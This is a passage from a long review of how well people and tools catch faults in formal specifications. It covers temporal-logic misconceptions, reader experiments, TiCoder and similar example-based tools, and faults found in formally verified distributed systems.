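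Without any further check, 32 per cent of the well-formed specifications were correct on HumanEval+ and 19 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The paper's headline gains of 12.0 and 42.9 per cent are relative to the strongest competing method in each setting.

The new method is the best of the three, but about four in ten of the specifications it accepted were still wrong. A more lenient count, which does not treat some solver timeouts as errors, leaves a third wrong on HumanEval+ and about two-fifths on LiveCodeBench. The models were small, and larger ones might do better. The method also accepted no specification for most tasks. This was partly right, since only 39 per cent of HumanEval+ tasks and 13 per cent of LiveCodeBench tasks had even one correct initial specification. But each method's score covers only the tasks for which it accepted something, so the new method may look better partly because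 it skips hard tasks.

The effect is smaller when shared errors are measured directly. When two specifications in the ordinary formal language were both wrong, they had the same meaning in 25.2 per cent of cases on HumanEval+ and 10.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench. With one specification from each artificial language, the figures fell to 21.9 and 5.7 per cent. Both artificial languages come from the same seeds, so a misreading common to all the seeds can enter both vocabularies. In most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the seeds was right.

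One disagreement exposed a gap in the task itself. The original task asks whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first, but doesn't say what the answer should be if the word to rotate is empty. Of 22 valid ordinary specifications, 13 shared the most common meaning, which required "true", and only two shared the version that required "false". In one artificial language, eight of the ten specifications required "false", while in the other all ten required "true". A vote among the ordinary specifications would have silently discarded the minority reading. Comparing the two languages produces a question that the user can answer without reading a formula: does "abc" count as containing the empty word? Dai and colleagues found this case by hand and leave open how often such a disagreement reflects a real ambiguity rather than a model's mistake.

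## Experiments on people reading specifications

A user can choose between two formalisations of a request that disagree by judging one case where they differ, but someone still has to read the formula when the formalisations agree or when there is only one. Most studies of how well people read formulas have used temporal logic, which engineers use to specify controllers, robots and protocols.

A temporal formula describes a *trace*, a sequence of states such as the successive settings of a panel of coloured lights. G ("always") and F ("now or at some later time") appeared in the printer example. The other common operators are X, for "in the next state", and U, for "until". The formula

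red U green

means that the green light is on in some state and that the red light is on in every state before it. The English word "until" is looser. A shop that is open until six closes at six, but here the red light may stay on after the green one comes on. A guard who stays at his post until somebody relieves him may wait forever, but here the green light has to come on. And if green is on in the first state, the formula holds even if red never comes on.

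### Common misreadings

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study such misreadings after two of them heard a roboticist introduce temporal logic incorrectly to an audience that did not notice. Experts often overlook what beginners find hard, so in the first round 90 students at an American university wrote questions for one another, and the team looked for patterns in the wrong answers. Three more groups then answered the most revealing questions: 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew the logic, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. They translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula.

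Two of the researchers sorted the wrong answers into categories and agreed closely in a final test. Four of the misconceptions look like this:

| Misconception | Formula | What people took it to mean | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined "always" | red → X green | Whenever red is on, green is on in the next state | If red is on in the first state, green is on in the second |
| Weak "until" | red U green | Green need not come on if red stays on forever | Green must come on |
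| Exclusive "until" | red U green | Red goes off when green comes on | Both may be on |
| "And then" | red ∧ green | Red is on, and then green | Both are on in the first state |

(The symbol ∧ means "and".)

The first of these errors was the most common when people wrote formulas, and it makes a specification far too weak. If an engineer writes "jammed → not granted" without a G in front, the formula forbids a grant during a jam only in the first state, so a proof will succeed easily but cover almost none of the system's behavior.

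Another error is harder to see. One question asked for a formula stating that the red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer was

F (red ∧ X G ¬red)

where ¬ means "not". It says that at some point red is on and that from the next state it stays off for good. A light that flashes ten times before going off for good also satisfies this, because the formula describes only the last flash. A right answer is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which keeps the light off before the flash as well. Twelve students in the second round and four of the researchers made this kind of mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found it in a published robotics paper too.

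The paper describes a common wrong answer, (G red) U ¬red, as unsatisfiable. This is a small mistake by specialists who had spent two years on misreadings, and it overlooks a vacuous case. The formula holds for any trace in which the red light is off in the first state, since there is then no earlier state in which "always red" would have to be true. It is still useless as a specification.

### Why writing goes worse than reading

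A later study used five more surveys. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested beginners on the ordinary logic, whose traces never end, and more experienced people on how it differs from a version for traces that stop, such as the run of a program that terminates. The two studies together give these error rates:

| Group | People | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
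|---|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | | |
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students thinking aloud, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| *Later study* | | | |
| British students, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| British students, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| People at or close to a research symposium, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| American beginners, before a lecture | 31 | 48% | 66% |
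| The same class, after a lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different questions, so comparisons between rows are rough. The symposium group did worse than the British students, but the students had just heard lectures on both versions of the logic. Only 11 of the 24 people in the symposium group said they knew the finite version well. Ten of the 24 finished in a 15-minute slot at the event, and the rest took longer or answered later.

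Every group did worse at writing than at reading, probably partly because a reader can see all the operators, while a writer must supply the ones that ordinary English leaves unsaid, such as the G implied by "if the printer is jammed, it grants nothing".

The scoring also favours reading formulas over writing them. A written formula is right only if it is equivalent to the intended one, but an English answer can be vague enough to pass even if the person has misunderstood the formula. Somebody who translates red U green as "red is on until green is on" may have either misconception about U, and Greenman and colleagues added the questions about traces partly for this reason. In the second round, 18 of the formulas people wrote were marked wrong although they fitted a reasonable reading of the question. "Blue will turn on", for example, may or may not imply that blue is off at first. The real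 gap between reading and writing is therefore probably smaller than the table shows, and people probably misread more formulas than their scores indicate.

Reading is the skill an auditor needs, especially if AI systems write the specifications. The best group misread 15 per cent of one-line formulas. If mistakes on different lines were independent, someone with that error rate would read a ten-line specification correctly only about 20 per cent of the time.

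A person can also translate every symbol correctly and miss what follows from them. In the later study, one formula for finite traces was

G (red → X (¬red ∧ X red))

After any state with red on, the light must go off for one state and then come back on. Each flash requires another two states later, so a trace in which red ever comes on can never end. A finite trace therefore satisfies the formula only if red never comes on, which makes the property vacuous. Seven answers missed this, including one that described the pattern accurately and added that the trace must have at least three states.

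### Practice and experience

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, turned the list of misconceptions into an online tutor. The tutor creates wrong answer options by altering a formula as someone with one of the misconceptions would. For example, it alters G (engine → F headlight), "whenever the engine is on, the headlight is on then or later", by dropping the G, dropping the F, or replacing the G with an F. A learner's wrong choice then points to a particular misconception. A random change, such as replacing the arrow with "and", would produce an option few people would choose.

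After a mistake, the tutor shows how the chosen formula differs from the right one, with an example trace. Once a learner has made five mistakes, it also explains the most likely misconception. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent of them wrong. The imagined "always" was again the most common error, accounting for 29 per cent of the wrong answers. These figures partly reflect the tutor's choice of questions, because the tutor asks people more about whatever they find hard.

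To examine whether the tutor teaches people to read formulas, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, relate the chance of a right answer to the number of questions a learner has already answered, adjusting for the learner and the difficulty of the formula. This analysis has no comparison group, and many users are taking a course at the same time, so any improvement could come from the course.

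The altered formulas might be useful in audits too. Lahiri asked for mutants that reflect the errors people make, and the tutor's rules supply them for temporal logic. A review tool could add or remove a G, compute a trace that satisfies only one of the two versions, and ask the auditor whether the specification should allow that trace. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues also want tools to check that users meant what they wrote, particularly where a formula fits a known misconception.

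Older experiments on the effect of experience used Z, a specification notation based on set theory and logic. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) summarises two groups of them. In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z sometimes relied on everyday habits of reasoning instead of logic, especially when a formula mentioned familiar things. They tended to treat a case as relevant merely because it used the same terms as the rule. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

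Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) reported more encouraging results. Students in a class on specification and verification interpreted Z symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent and incomplete operations 63 per cent. But the students were studying the subject at the time, and they scored lowest on incomplete operations, the task that seems closest to an auditor's search for a missing condition.

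### Judging what a specification allows

An auditor has to understand each formula in a specification and also decide whether everything the specification allows is acceptable. Siu and colleagues tested whether people can do this because they doubted the common claim among researchers that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. Three cited some social science to support it, and none had tested it on anyone except the paper's own authors.

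In the experiment, a blue team of robots plays capture the flag on a grid. It must reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never move. Each participant saw a map and a specification in *signal temporal logic*, or STL, which attaches time limits to the operators, so that F[0,10] means "at some time from step 0 to step 10". She then chose one of three answers:

- every plan that satisfies the specification wins (valid)
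- no plan can satisfy it (invalid)
- some plan satisfies it but loses (invalid)

A simplified specification shows why this is difficult:

F[0,10] at flag ∧ F[0,20] at home

In English, the formula is "at some time in the first ten steps the robot is at the flag, and at some time in the first 20 steps it is at home". A robot that starts at home satisfies the second half before it moves, so it may go to the flag and stay there. Most readers will instead picture a robot that reaches the flag within ten steps and is home by step 20, a plan that wins. The English version makes the problem no easier to see than the formula does.

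Sixty-two people completed the experiment. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited members of formal methods groups. Each person judged 30 of 60 cases and earned 67 cents for every right answer, with a bonus for the highest scores. Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 right (45 per cent), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would average 50 per cent, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

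Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text with every symbol translated, or as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The length of a specification and the depth of its nesting made no significant difference either, although the longest specification had 49 symbols, which is not long by industrial standards.

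People were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that participants looked for one winning plan, found it and stopped. They also reanalysed the answers about traces from the 2022 study by Greenman and colleagues and found signs of the same pattern, with people having more trouble recognising when a trace broke a formula than when it satisfied one.

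This is the wrong bias for an auditor, because approval from a reviewer who approves most faulty specifications adds little confidence. The experiment does not give an exact detection rate, though, because if a participant said that no plan could satisfy a specification when some plan satisfied it and lost, her answer counted as wrong even though she had recognised that the specification was faulty.

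Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they were right. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale, and the average ratings for right and wrong answers differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident throughout, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference, but the result gives some reason not to accept an expert's assurance in place of a check.

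Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and experts' scores varied widely. Siu and colleagues note that these experts normally work with specifications at a higher level and seldom check them by hand. They suggest that practice in finding ways to break rules, which auditors and quality inspectors get, might help more than practice in writing rules.

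### Asking people to show their work

If people approve a specification after imagining one good plan, making them work through concrete plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tested this with 55 people and a simpler game. A robot must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of the red players, which again stand still. Each participant judged ten specifications, answering only whether each one always leads to a win or could lead to a loss.

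One group only had to answer. The second had to draw routes first. Before answering "always wins", they had to draw three routes that satisfied the specification and won, and before answering "could lose", they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. The third group did the same, but software rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | Average accuracy (± standard deviation) | Average time |
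|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken and did not significantly improve accuracy, which averaged 65 per cent overall. All three groups did better than chance, but Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60 to 70 per cent unacceptable for most practical uses.

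The number of people behind these averages is unclear. The researchers excluded from the main analysis four of the 55 participants who thought aloud and another eight who seemed to have given up, for instance by spending less than a minute on each question. That leaves 43, but the statistical test comparing the groups implies 45. The test's reported F of 0.0804 also does not fit its p-value of 0.453, whereas 0.804 would. These look like clerical errors, and the conclusion holds either way.

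A more serious limit is the size of the groups, about 15 people each. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the true effect of drawing routes with feedback could be anything from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16, so the experiment rules out a dramatic improvement but not a useful one. A single session also could not show what longer training might achieve.

Without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes people drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was faulty, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it than people who rightly rejected it. Those who approved it had presumably found three winning routes, which is little evidence that the other routes it allows also win. Many of those who rejected it had drawn a losing route that the specification did not allow, so their verdict was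 correct but their counterexample was invalid. An auditor who reports a counterexample should therefore use software to confirm that the specification allows it.

Unlike the first experiment, this one found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and faulty specifications. The tendency to approve may depend on the game or on the number of answers offered, or this smaller study may have missed it. No replication that would decide between these explanations appears to have been published. Neither experiment found a link between confidence and accuracy. In this one, none of the three groups was significantly more confident when right.

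The rise from 45 to 65 per cent does not show progress, because the experiments differed in several ways. Random guessing scores 33 per cent with the three answers offered in the first experiment and 50 per cent with the two offered in the second. If people either know an answer or pick one at random, the averages imply that they knew about 18 per cent of the answers in the first experiment and 30 per cent in the second. Even that comparison is doubtful, because people who lean towards "valid" do not guess at random. The second experiment also used a different game, longer specifications (43 to 97 symbols), and a sample that excluded people who gave up.

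### Explanations from language models

The English text in the first experiment was a literal, symbol-by-symbol translation, but a language model can also explain the formula. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models write a short explanation with each formula, linking parts of the requirement to parts of the formula. The paper also discusses software that draws the formula as a timeline. The aim is to let people without training in temporal logic judge whether a formula matches what they meant.

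Such an explanation could point out a consequence that a literal translation hides, for example that the robot may go home before it fetches the flag. But a model that has misread the requirement may repeat the mistake when it explains the formula, and a fluent explanation might make a reader more inclined to approve the formula.

Visualisations also need testing. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues considered giving their beginners a link to an existing visualiser for temporal logic but decided against it, because nobody had validated the tool and people might have misunderstood it in new ways. A fair trial would compare detection rates with and without explanations, and include some wrong explanations.

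### How far the tasks resemble professional review

None of the participants audited a system they already knew. Siu and colleagues point out that all their participants were new to the game and did not know how often its specifications were valid. These participants earned a little money for each right answer but did not risk their jobs on a wrong one, as a professional might. Greenman and colleagues also acknowledge that people read their formulas without a practical purpose or a solver.

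The most important difference may be that participants had no solver. The experiments therefore measure unaided reading. In both games, the researchers could state precisely what counts as winning, so software could have searched for a losing plan instead of people judging the specification by eye. Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for wishes that are hard to formalise, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". An auditor with good tools needs to judge by eye only the questions that the tools cannot decide, but these include what people want.

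People who use tools still need to understand the formula, because a mistake that appears in both the system and its specification produces no counterexample, as Greenman and colleagues note.

Professionals also have more time, colleagues to consult and knowledge of the subject, which should help them, but their specifications are longer and the goals behind them are less clear than "win the game". We don't know which of these differences matters more, so neither 45 nor 65 per cent can be taken as the accuracy of professional review. Given these results, though, anyone who relies on experts to find faults by reading a specification should have measured how many they find.

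Some participants found a better way to read specifications. One told Hurley and colleagues, "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged," and so looked for the worst plan the specification allowed instead of a good one. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to do this, and testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose jobs involve looking for loopholes. Siu and colleagues also suggest changing the task. One option is to ask people which of several specifications is valid, so that they cannot simply approve the one they are shown. Another is to show example runs beside the formula, much as the programming tool TiCoder shows its users test cases to accept or reject.

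## Experiments on people judging examples

Someone who cannot read a temporal formula can usually say whether a jammed printer should grant a request. Several tools therefore work out what a program or specification does in one concrete case and show it to a person, who judges whether it is acceptable. The person does not have to invent the case or check it against the formula by eye. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, people went wrong at this in a third of the routes they drew without feedback.

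The choice of case matters because approving [1,2,3] as the result of sorting [3,1,2] does not distinguish "ascending" from "strictly ascending" order.

### How TiCoder picks a question

TiCoder, a tool first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), picks cases by comparing candidate programs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain the method. A language model writes many programs for the same request, and also many tests, each of which pairs an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test and scores the test by how evenly it divides the programs into those that pass and those that fail:

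score = smaller group ÷ larger group

A test that every program passes scores 0, and one that half of them pass scores 1. The user sees the highest-scoring test and answers that it should pass, that it should fail, or that the request does not cover that input.

Lahiri illustrates this with a request to find the elements that two lists share. One test proposes that [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] share [2,3]. Another proposes that [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] share [2,2]. Suppose the model has written five programs:

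| What the program returns | Number of programs | Result for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | Result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shared element once | 2 | [2,3] | [2] |
| Shared elements with their repeats | 2 | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| Everything in either list | 1 | [1,2,3,4] | [1,2,3] |

Four programs pass the test with expected output [2,3] and one fails it, for a score of 1/4. Two pass the test with expected output [2,2] and three fail it, for a score of 2/3, so TiCoder shows the user that test. In Lahiri's example, the user answers "no" because she wants each element once. TiCoder discards the two programs that returned [2,2] and scores the other test again on the remaining three. Two pass and one fails, for a score of 1/2. The user answers "yes", and TiCoder also discards the program that returned everything in either list. The two remaining programs give the same output as each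 other on both inputs.

In a second version of the tool, the user supplies the output herself. Typing [2] would have eliminated all three wrong programs at once.

An auditor could choose among candidate specifications in the same way, provided software can evaluate them on a case. But TiCoder looks only for differences between the candidates it has, so it misses any misreading they all share, as double formalisation does. If all five programs had kept the repeats, for example, the test with [2,2] would have scored 0, and there would have been no reason to show it.

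### The TiCoder experiment

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the tool on 15 people, who each did three short Python tasks. Each task came with five programs, one correct and four faulty, and participants had to pick the correct one or say that none was. In one task, they saw all five programs at once. In another, they first said whether each of two tests should pass, and in the third, they first supplied the expected outputs of two tests. In those two tasks, the tool removed every program that contradicted their answers before showing them the rest.

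| | All five programs, no tests | Participant says whether tests should pass | Participant supplies outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental load reported (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40 to 84 per cent is statistically significant, but the rise to 64 per cent and the differences in time are not. Participants reported a significantly lower load with both versions of the tool.

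The study was small. It lists six participants from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. The design called for 15 trials of each arrangement, but the published averages fit 6 right answers out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17. Two more wrong answers among the 13 would have lowered that average from 84 per cent to 69.

The set-up also favoured the tool. The researchers chose tasks for which the model could write useful tests, and made sure that each test caught one or two of the programs. Somebody who judged both tests correctly had only three or four programs left to choose from, so even a blind guess was somewhat more likely to be right. Verdicts counted as right if they agreed with the benchmark's reference program, rather than with any intentions of the participants' own, and participants could ask the researchers what the task meant.

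People sometimes misjudged the cases. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the list [1,2,4,6] with the proposed output 0 correctly approved it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3, the first gap inside the list. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had proposed 3, people might not have caught the error. In another task, everyone rejected the wrong outputs they were shown, but the one the paper describes was easy to spot because it treated "Hello_world" as consisting of lower-case letters.

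An audit tool could hide the specification's output, ask the reviewer for her own answer, and compare the two. If they differ, either may be wrong, and someone should look at the case again.

To try TiCoder on more tasks, the researchers replaced the user with the reference program, which never makes a mistake. On 427 tasks, the share for which a version of GPT-4 put a right program first rose from 67 per cent to 82 after one pass-or-fail answer and 84 after five. Supplying outputs raised it to 86. It could hardly have gone higher, because for about 13 per cent of the tasks none of the model's 100 programs was right. (The paper claims an average gain of about 46 percentage points across models and benchmarks, but the scores in its own table give an average of about 33.)

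### Which cases to show

TiCoder needs several candidates, but an auditor often has only one specification. A *model finder*, such as the one in Alloy, can still find concrete situations that the specification allows, though the first one it shows is usually arbitrary. *Aluminum* (Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues, 2013) modifies Alloy to show only *minimal* scenarios, which contain no more than the specification requires, and lets the user add to them step by step.

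In *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, Danas (2016) ran crowdsourced experiments on whether minimal counterexamples help people reason about specifications. Further studies gave advanced students minimal and maximal examples, unsatisfiable cores, and explanations that trace a fact in an example back to the parts of the specification that caused it. Most of these did not help, and some misled the students.

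One possible reason is that a reader of a minimal case cannot tell whether something is missing because the specification forbids it or because it was not required. For example, if a timetable specification produces a case with one teacher, one class and one room, the reader cannot tell whether the specification allows two classes to share the room.

The cases a specification accepts can show that it is too weak, but not that it is too strong. If a specification of sorting demands strictly ascending order and the same elements, every output it accepts is correctly sorted. The fault shows only in the cases it rejects, such as the correct output [1,2,2] for the input [2,1,2]. In *Applying Cognitive Principles*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of showing people rejected cases, using controlled studies and think-aloud sessions. The rejected cases helped in some settings,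 but the effect of showing several cases at once was less clear. A tool would still have to choose rejected cases carefully, since most rejected outputs deserve rejection and an auditor learns little from them.

### Displays for temporal logic

*STL Debugger* produces examples for signal temporal logic, the notation that Siu and colleagues' participants found hard. The user enters a formula, and the tool computes and plots a signal that satisfies it, such as the positions of two cars over time. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) used it in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* while writing formulas for dangerous situations on motorways, such as a car cutting in. They found that an early formula for "danger" was too loose when the tool produced an example with two cars too far apart to affect each other.

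It can also show what a revision changed, by searching for a signal that satisfies

old formula ∧ ¬ new formula

Any signal the search finds is allowed by the old version of the specification but forbidden by the new one. Swapping the two formulas gives a signal that only the new version allows. An auditor who receives a revised specification could judge these signals without reading either formula.

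Some of these researchers helped develop STL Debugger, and they describe their own use of it rather than an experiment. Their account is good evidence that examples can expose a fault to specialists who are looking for one, but it does not include a detection rate.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* also gives no detection rate for ltl2timeline, the software that draws formulas as timelines. The paper's experiments measure how well language models write formulas, not whether timelines help people judge them. A timeline must represent every trace the formula allows, so readers need more explanation to interpret it than they would for a single example trace.

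People can also judge traces, or sequences of events, while a specification is being developed. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) turns instructions for an agent playing Minecraft, such as "sleep at night", into automata that accept or reject traces. A language model judges most of the traces, and a person can correct the result by judging a trace or demonstrating the right behaviour. The researchers used human corrections only to demonstrate the method, so we don't know how accurately ordinary users would make them.

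### Reading a program as text

A few cases leave most of a program's behaviour unseen. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, *verifiable literate programming*, that gives the user an English version of the whole program and directs her to the lines most likely to be wrong.

Software parses the Python code and translates most of it by fixed rules. Each kind of construction has its own English pattern, so a loop might become "For each document in document_collection, extract keywords from document". Because the rules work only from the code, their translation cannot hide a misreading as a model's own explanation might. Calls to library functions and some compact expressions have no readable fixed translation, so a language model writes a short phrase for them, while the rules still supply the inputs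 and the destination of the result.

A language model then splits the request into single requirements and links each one to lines of the text. It looks for requirements with no matching line, lines that match no requirement, and linked pairs that conflict. The interface highlights each suspicious line with a question, and the user can accept the suggested change, keep the line, or explain what she meant. After she approves the text, a bounded model checker tests the code against any properties stated there, searching for violations up to a fixed limit.

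When the algorithm is complicated, the text gives properties instead of steps. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a sorting function whose output must be ordered and contain the same elements as the input. This again does not specify how often each element must occur, so English that follows fixed rules can still be vague where the property is precise.

They examined programs that two models had written for 148 hard tasks to find out how many bugs such text could reveal. Two experienced programmers judged that the text made visible 156 of the 191 bugs in DeepSeek V4 Flash's programs (82 per cent) and 169 of the 203 in Claude Opus 4.7's (83 per cent). Most of the remaining bugs concerned details of Python and its libraries. Of the visible bugs, 44 to 47 per cent came from requests that left something unspecified. For example, a program might drop records that the user expected to keep.

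The programmers had the test cases and the error message in front of them, so they knew what had gone wrong before they looked for it in the text. The percentages are therefore not detection rates, and a user who does not know that there is a bug will presumably find fewer bugs.

In the main evaluation, a language model with access to the reference solution played the user. The share of tasks solved rose from between 28.7 and 73.2 per cent, depending on the model and the benchmark, to between 65.4 and 93.5 per cent, and the method beat TiCoder and two other interactive tools. On a set of finance tasks, GPT-5.4 produced an average of 86 questions per program, and about 45 per cent of them led to no change in the code. Unlike the simulated user, a person gets tired, and after dismissing 30 false alarms may well dismiss a question that points to a real error.

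Four professional programmers and four people with little experience also tried the method. Each did two tasks with each of the four tools, for a total of 16 trials per tool. The new method slowed people down on short tasks, but came close to the best available trade-off between time and correctness on longer ones. Participants rated it highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident about using the code. The confidence rating is weak evidence that the code deserved confidence, because confidence hardly tracked accuracy when people read formulas.

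The first program was wrong in all eight tasks, so the experiment could not measure how often users approve changes to a program that was already right. Yuan and colleagues also did not separately test whether the text matches the code, because fixed rules produce most of the text. Skipping this test is reasonable for the loops and conditions, but less so for the phrases that the language model writes.

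### Liking a specification and finding its faults

In some studies, people only give their opinion of a specification. In *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 17 students trained in the notation rated specifications for 14 C functions. Each function had five specifications, four written by automatic tools and one by people, and the students did not know which was which. They scored each specification from 1 to 5 on how much it helped them understand the program and how well it captured what the program was meant to do.

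On a larger benchmark, the researchers had also measured how many of the specifications written by people each tool could match. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, the results compare with the students' marks as follows:

| Source | Reference specifications matched | Average mark for capturing what was intended |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 16% | 1.62 |
| Preguss | 31% | 2.93 |
| SpecGen | 60% | 3.92 |
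| SpecSyn | 76% | 4.07 |
| People | 100%, by definition | 3.95 |

The marks separate very weak specifications from better ones but do not reliably distinguish among the better ones. The differences between SpecGen, SpecSyn and the human reference are not statistically significant, although SpecGen failed to match two-fifths of the reference on the benchmark. However, the students rated only functions for which every tool had produced output, and the gap may be smaller on those functions.

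The researchers did not ask the students to find faults. A specification that lacks a condition can still be clear, accurate as far as it goes and pleasant to read, and people who had not thought of the empty list would probably rate "ascending" highly. If the researchers had removed a condition from some of the specifications and asked which ones were incomplete, they could have measured how often the same 17 students detected the omissions.

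### Too few cases, and wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues criticise methods like TiCoder because test cases cover only a sample of a program's behaviour and can miss subtle faults. Any finite set of cases has this limitation, but ten well-chosen cases were enough to expose about 94 per cent of the faulty specifications in Cunha and Macedo's experiment. However, an auditor has to judge the correct result of each case without a reference answer, and she will get some wrong.

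Suppose she judges each case correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and that only one of the ten cases exposes the fault. The chance that she objects to that case is then 0.94 × 0.95, or about 89 per cent, which is only slightly worse. Sound specifications suffer much more. The chance that she judges all ten cases correctly is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so she will raise at least one mistaken objection to about 40 per cent of them. The 95 per cent is an assumption, and the true figure surely depends on the subject and on how the tool presents the case.

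A mistaken objection wastes time but does little harm if somebody rechecks the case before changing the specification. TiCoder, however, acts on each answer immediately, so one wrong answer makes it discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore want users to be able to skip a case they are unsure about. That option matters more to an auditor whose verdict others will rely on than to a programmer choosing between drafts, who can start again.

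Mistaken approval is more dangerous, and a second reviewer may not prevent it. Half the participants asked for the smallest missing number in [1,2,4,6] gave the same wrong answer. If half of all reviewers made this mistake, two working separately would both make it a quarter of the time. A different example might work better than a second reviewer. The list [5,6] has no gap inside it, so anyone looking for a gap would probably have reread the request.

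## Faults found in formally verified systems

The experiments on reading formulas and judging examples used small tasks with answers the researchers already knew. Evidence about larger systems comes mostly from people who looked for faults in systems that already had finished proofs. It matters to an auditor whether those faults lay in the specification, an assumption, surrounding code that the proof didn't cover, or the tools that check the proof.

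### Three distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each has a machine-checked proof about what clients can see when they read the data. The researchers read the code and specifications, listed each system's assumptions, guessed what might go wrong and tested their guesses. They also built a *fuzzer*, a program that disturbs a system's environment, for example by duplicating network packets, cutting disk writes short or returning errors from the operating system. When they found a fault in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

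"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 faults. Two were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and 11 were in what the paper calls the *shim layer*, the mostly unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of the shim-layer faults could make a server crash or hang.

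One of Chapar's faults arose because the proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that may lose packets or deliver them twice. For example, one client stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. If the network delivers the first update again, the server puts "NA" back. A third client can then see the reply but not the request that caused it, which Chapar was meant to prevent.

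Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds whenever the network behaves as the proof states. They are right, so one can describe the fault either as bad code (the shim should have discarded the duplicate) or as a false assumption. A programmer will fix the code, but an auditor who never sees it could still have asked which protocol the servers use and whether that protocol meets the proof's assumptions.

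One fault in Verdi was in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. The function ran on the leading server and used a little more stack memory for each request that another server was missing, so a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the leading server. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use, so the guarantee depended on the hidden assumption that the stack never runs out.

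Whether the gap in IronFleet's specification is a fault depends on what users want. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, receives no reply and sends the request again. IronFleet's code recognised the repeated request and added 1 only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove the protection, and the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the gap, that their definition of correct behaviour did not include this protection, and that the application could handle repeated requests itself. They added a comment to the source code to say so, where users who expect each request to take effect once can now learn that the specification does not guarantee it.

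Chapar's specification fault was simpler. A test program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post about a photo could also see the photo. It named the wrong variable, so it checked for the post immediately after establishing that the post was there, a check that could never fail.

The tool faults were the most alarming, although none caused a running server to behave incorrectly. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on starting. The build program read Dafny's first message, which reported no errors, but stopped before the message about the crash. As a result, the build program accepted every program, including one that asserted "false". In a separate fault, interrupting Dafny on Linux or macOS produced a message that the files had passed.

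Fonseca and colleagues recommend a different kind of test for each location:

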